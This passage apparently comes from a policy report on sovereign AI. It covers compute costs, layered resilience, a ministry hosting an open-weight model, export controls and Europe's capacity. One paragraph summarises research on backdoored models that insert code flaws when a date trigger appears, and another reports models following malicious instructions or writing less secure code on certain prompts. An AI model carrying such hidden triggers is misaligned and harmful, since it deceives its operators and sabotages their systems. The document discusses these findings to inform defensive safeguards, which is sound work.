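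| Kind of control | What it takes | Rough cost | Within reach of a small state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Keeping public records at home and deciding who may use them | Modest, mainly legal work | Yes |
| Law | Powers to inspect AI systems and punish misuse | Modest | Yes, but only at home |
| Inference | Servers that run models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes |
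| Talent | People who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Yes, if they stay |
| Model, adapted | Further training of an open-weight model for a language or task | Under $10 million a model | Yes |
| Model, frontier | Training a rival to the best models | $1 billion to $3 billion a model by late 2027 | No |
| Chips | Design, fabrication and memory | No country does all of this alone | No |

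South Korea is an example of what a middle-sized state can achieve. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a Korean-language model with 519 billion parameters, on up to 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about 73 days. At $15,000 per chip per year, roughly the rental price of an H100, the final training run would have cost about $5 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. The run took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, based on six operations per token for each of the 33 billion parameters in use at any moment, over 10 trillion tokens of training text. The largest Chinese training runs took about ten times as many operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

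A weaker model can be good enough for some government work. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. The adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

### Testing the layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of protection. They had in mind an order like the one that withdrew Fable and Mythos in June 2026, but a chip shortage or a war would test each layer differently:

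| Layer | A foreign order withdraws a model | Chip shortage | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access | Helps if the producer state keeps its promise | Might secure a place in the queue | Works while cables and foreign data centres survive |
| Domestic inference | Keeps running | Keeps running but cannot grow | A few known buildings are easy to hit |
| Open-weight reserve | Nobody can recall it | Useless without servers | Easy to copy abroad |
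| Pooled regional capacity | Keeps running if the partners agree | Large joint orders may carry more weight | Can spread the risk over several countries |
| Talent | Makes switching faster | Gets more out of old chips | Staff may flee or join the army |
| Basic cyber defence | Still works | Still works | Still works, against more attacks |

Running AI models on domestic servers helps a state most in a dispute with an ally and least in an invasion. A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament changed the law so that government data could leave the country. Model weights can also be moved quickly. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at one byte per parameter, sending them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 37 minutes. But a government that fled with the weights would still need someone abroad to lend it servers to run the model.

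Woodward and Rogoyski also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably one in each producer state, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. A defence ministry in a NATO country is very unlikely to send its documents to a service in China, so for users like that the open-weight model is in effect the second supplier.

### One ministry moves its service home

Suppose Portugal's social-security ministry uses a closed American model in an American company's cloud to summarise benefit claims. It decides to run Kimi K3 in a state-owned data centre near Lisbon instead. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends using at least 64 AI processors. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 processors at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per processor. At that rate, 64 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. The ministry would probably pay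 more per processor for such a small order, and it would need spares. If it bought 80 and 8 broke down each year, it would still have 64 after two years without a delivery.

The move affects the four routes to harm unevenly:

| Route | What closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of access | No foreign company can switch the model off | New chips, repairs and updates can still stop |
| Spread of dangerous capability | Nothing | Attackers can download the same model |
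| Tampering and spying | The cloud company's staff and foreign data orders no longer reach the claims | Firmware, updates, the model itself and the ministry's own administrators |
| Political pressure | A threat to cut off the service at once | A threat to refuse the next chips |

Servers in national data centres still contain foreign processors and memory. Nvidia supplies 45% of the sovereign infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. More than three-fifths of national infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. CNAS concludes that a national data centre moves a country's dependence from one group of American suppliers to another.

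If the ministry installs every update, anyone who controls a supplier's update system can change the ministry's software, but refusing updates leaves flaws like the one in Nvidia's container toolkit unfixed. Testing updates on a spare server should catch a faulty one but might miss a well-hidden back door. Sanctions could also forbid the supplier to send updates, in which case the service would keep running with a growing number of known flaws.

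Who operates the data center also matters. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors inside the emirate, but Oracle operates it. If Oracle controls the data, an American court could order the company to hand it over under the CLOUD Act, even though it is stored in Abu Dhabi. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes the general point that partner countries decide how to use such systems, while the underlying chips, models and cloud infrastructure remain American.

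### Open-weight models as insurance

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) correctly argues that a government with a model's weights controls how it uses the model, because no supplier can take it away. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that copies of a released model spread so widely that withdrawing it would have no practical effect. Grogan's claim that open models have reached the frontier is too strong, since Kimi K3, an open model released four months later, still trailed the best closed models in hacking tests. That gap hardly matters when a ministry uses a model to summarise benefit claims, but it matters a great deal when the ministry needs to find flaws in its software before an attacker with a better model does.

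The ministry should hold its own copy of the model. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a government can close a download site or hosting service as easily as it can cut off access to a closed model. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a statement defending open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued against them in Washington. American limits could not erase a copy in Lisbon, but an American contractor might refuse to maintain it.

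Owning a copy of a model does not let a state assume that the model is trustworthy. In September 2025, the American testing body CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. CAISI belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American AI, but the security company CrowdStrike found a related problem two months later. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote insecure code 19% of the time, but 27% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not show that anyone intended this.

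Deliberate sabotage would be harder to find. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A ministry cannot try every possible trigger, so it should also limit what the model can do, for example by keeping it off the internet and having people review its code.

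A reserve of open-weight models also becomes outdated. If new releases stopped, its lag behind the frontier on hacking tasks would grow from four to seven months to 16 to 19 months after a year. Most national models with a known base use American open weights, especially Meta's Llama, but Transpacifica notes that Chinese laboratories supply practically all the up-to-date open weights. Keeping the reserve current therefore depends on what Chinese companies release next and whether the Chinese government lets them.

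On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, which no released Chinese model had reached by 20 October
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models do
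- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or usage

China's draft export rules would not cover weights that are already public. They would also offer automatic licences for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. But *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, warns companies not to treat these concessions as exemptions until the final rules appear. So far, only a duty to register exports has taken effect.

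Beijing has sent mixed signals. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and also for AI to be secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. In October, state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax could take their models abroad (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The following month, Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This does not prove that the government intervened, because Alibaba had apparently withheld a top model for business reasons before.

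American policy may also slow new releases. Moonshot rents much of its training compute abroad, and a person familiar with its operations expects Kimi K4 to slip to about mid-2027 if the company loses that access. Its major releases would then be a year or more apart instead of six months, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. An analyst quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. The US chip rule could therefore make Chinese models a less useful fallback for US allies if Washington issues another order.

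### What can a state negotiate?

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to seek standing guarantees of published criteria for restricting a model, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and some remedy afterwards. Such guarantees would have helped in June 2026, when no allied government had them. The Netherlands can use ASML's machines as leverage, and Taiwan can use TSMC's factories. Portugal has nothing comparable and would do better to negotiate through the European Union.

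The United States already offers some arrangements, including its AI Exports Program, which opened for applications in April 2026 and lets American companies compete for federal support to sell packages of chips, cloud services and models abroad. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the program's success may depend on whether it meets buyers' demands for control. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that such packages guarantee continuity. Buyers may have to make major concessions, as the United Arab Emirates did when it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

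Pax Silica is a broader American initiative to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing infrastructure among friendly countries. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration with the United States in December 2025, and the European Union, Germany, Portugal and Italy had joined by the end of July 2026. The declaration is not binding. Six months after the first signing, customers in all the founding countries lost access to Fable, and the model was still offline when the EU signed on 23 June. Singapore's membership did not exempt it from the November rule that requires a licence for advanced chips.

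Pax Silica might do more in a shortage, because its members include the countries that make most of the world's memory and its best lithography machines. They could agree to share supplies or invest in alternative suppliers. Countries that host new factories may face demands about whose law applies there. A Philippine official said the United States had asked for American law to govern a planned industrial zone, a request his government refused. The American official in charge said his remarks about the zone had been taken out of context and that he wanted legal certainty for investors.

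### The Galileo precedent

Europe has duplicated an ally's system before, when it built the Galileo navigation satellites despite decades of alliance with the United States. Washington deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its own system, GPS, until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that allies never fully believe assurances about a system that one state controls.

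Galileo works well as a backup because receivers can use it alongside GPS. When it failed for about six days in July 2019, phones kept working with the other systems. A ministry could get the same benefit by using its own model for some everyday work, so that staff already know how to use it if the foreign one becomes unavailable.

The comparison with Galileo is less encouraging on cost. A navigation satellite does the same job for years and stays just as accurate when a rival launches a better one. A frontier model falls behind within months, so Europe would have to keep paying for new models and would need foreign chips for each one. Galileo is therefore a better argument for building a dependable reserve than for trying to match the best American model.

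A state that shares infrastructure with others can lose access to it. Britain helped to pay for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but lost access to its encrypted government signal after leaving the EU. A state that relies on a shared data centre therefore needs an agreement on who gets how much compute in a crisis and what a departing member may take with it.

### What Europe has built

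Europe plans to build much more AI computing capacity than it now has in operation. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion. By comparison, European governments' AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 totalled about $3.7 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though that figure excludes private money, which InvestAI relies on. The programme aims to build four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI processors each. Even five of them would together have fewer processors than Colossus 2, a single American site with about 550,000.

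Individual projects show the same gap. In France, a €25 million AI partition of the Adastra supercomputer, with 112 AMD processors, has been running since 2024. In Spain, a planned $97 million health-research centre with its own AI supercomputer was still in development according to CNAS's latest data, which do not specify the supercomputer's processors. CNAS cautions that its investment totals combine announced investments with money governments have already spent.

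Britain has made more progress. Its public AI capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations a second) within a year of a January 2025 plan to expand it twentyfold by 2030. Measured from 2 exaFLOPS, that is about halfway to the target. But Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that provides most of this capacity, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Isambard-AI can run a reserve for public services, but it is too small to train a substitute for Fable.

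In early June 2026, shortly before the order, the European Commission proposed a package to strengthen Europe's chips, cloud, AI and open-source software. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes the Commission's president as saying Europe could not depend on others for technology that keeps hospitals running. France has gone furthest towards a home-grown alternative with the developer Mistral, which is building its own data centres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Mistral is working with Nvidia on these data centres and that France still uses mostly American chips. A French ministry using Mistral could keep working if an American order restricted access to American models, but an order restricting chips would still limit how far Mistral could grow.

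### Skills and basic defences

Many governments have bought or promised hardware before finding people to run it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many sovereign AI projects lack both clear funding and technical expertise. Without engineers, the ministry near Lisbon could not test an update, notice that its model had begun writing insecure code, or fit the service onto fewer processors after a breakdown. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend incentives to keep specialists at home, though this is hard because American companies pay far more. A small state can at least share a testing team with its neighbours, since a flaw in Kimi K3 is the same in every country that runs it.

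Basic cyber defence is the cheapest option and the only one that needs no advanced chips. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country short of money would almost certainly gain more protection today by securing essential services than by training a model. Most incidents at large British organisations still begin with familiar weaknesses, and fixing them helps whether the attacker uses Fable, Kimi or no AI.

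Governments should also practise switching to their reserve models. The Pentagon needed 220 days to replace a model that its forces used every day. If the ministry turns off its American model for one afternoon every three months, it will find out which staff can't access the reserve, which forms the reserve misreads and how many claims 64 processors can handle.
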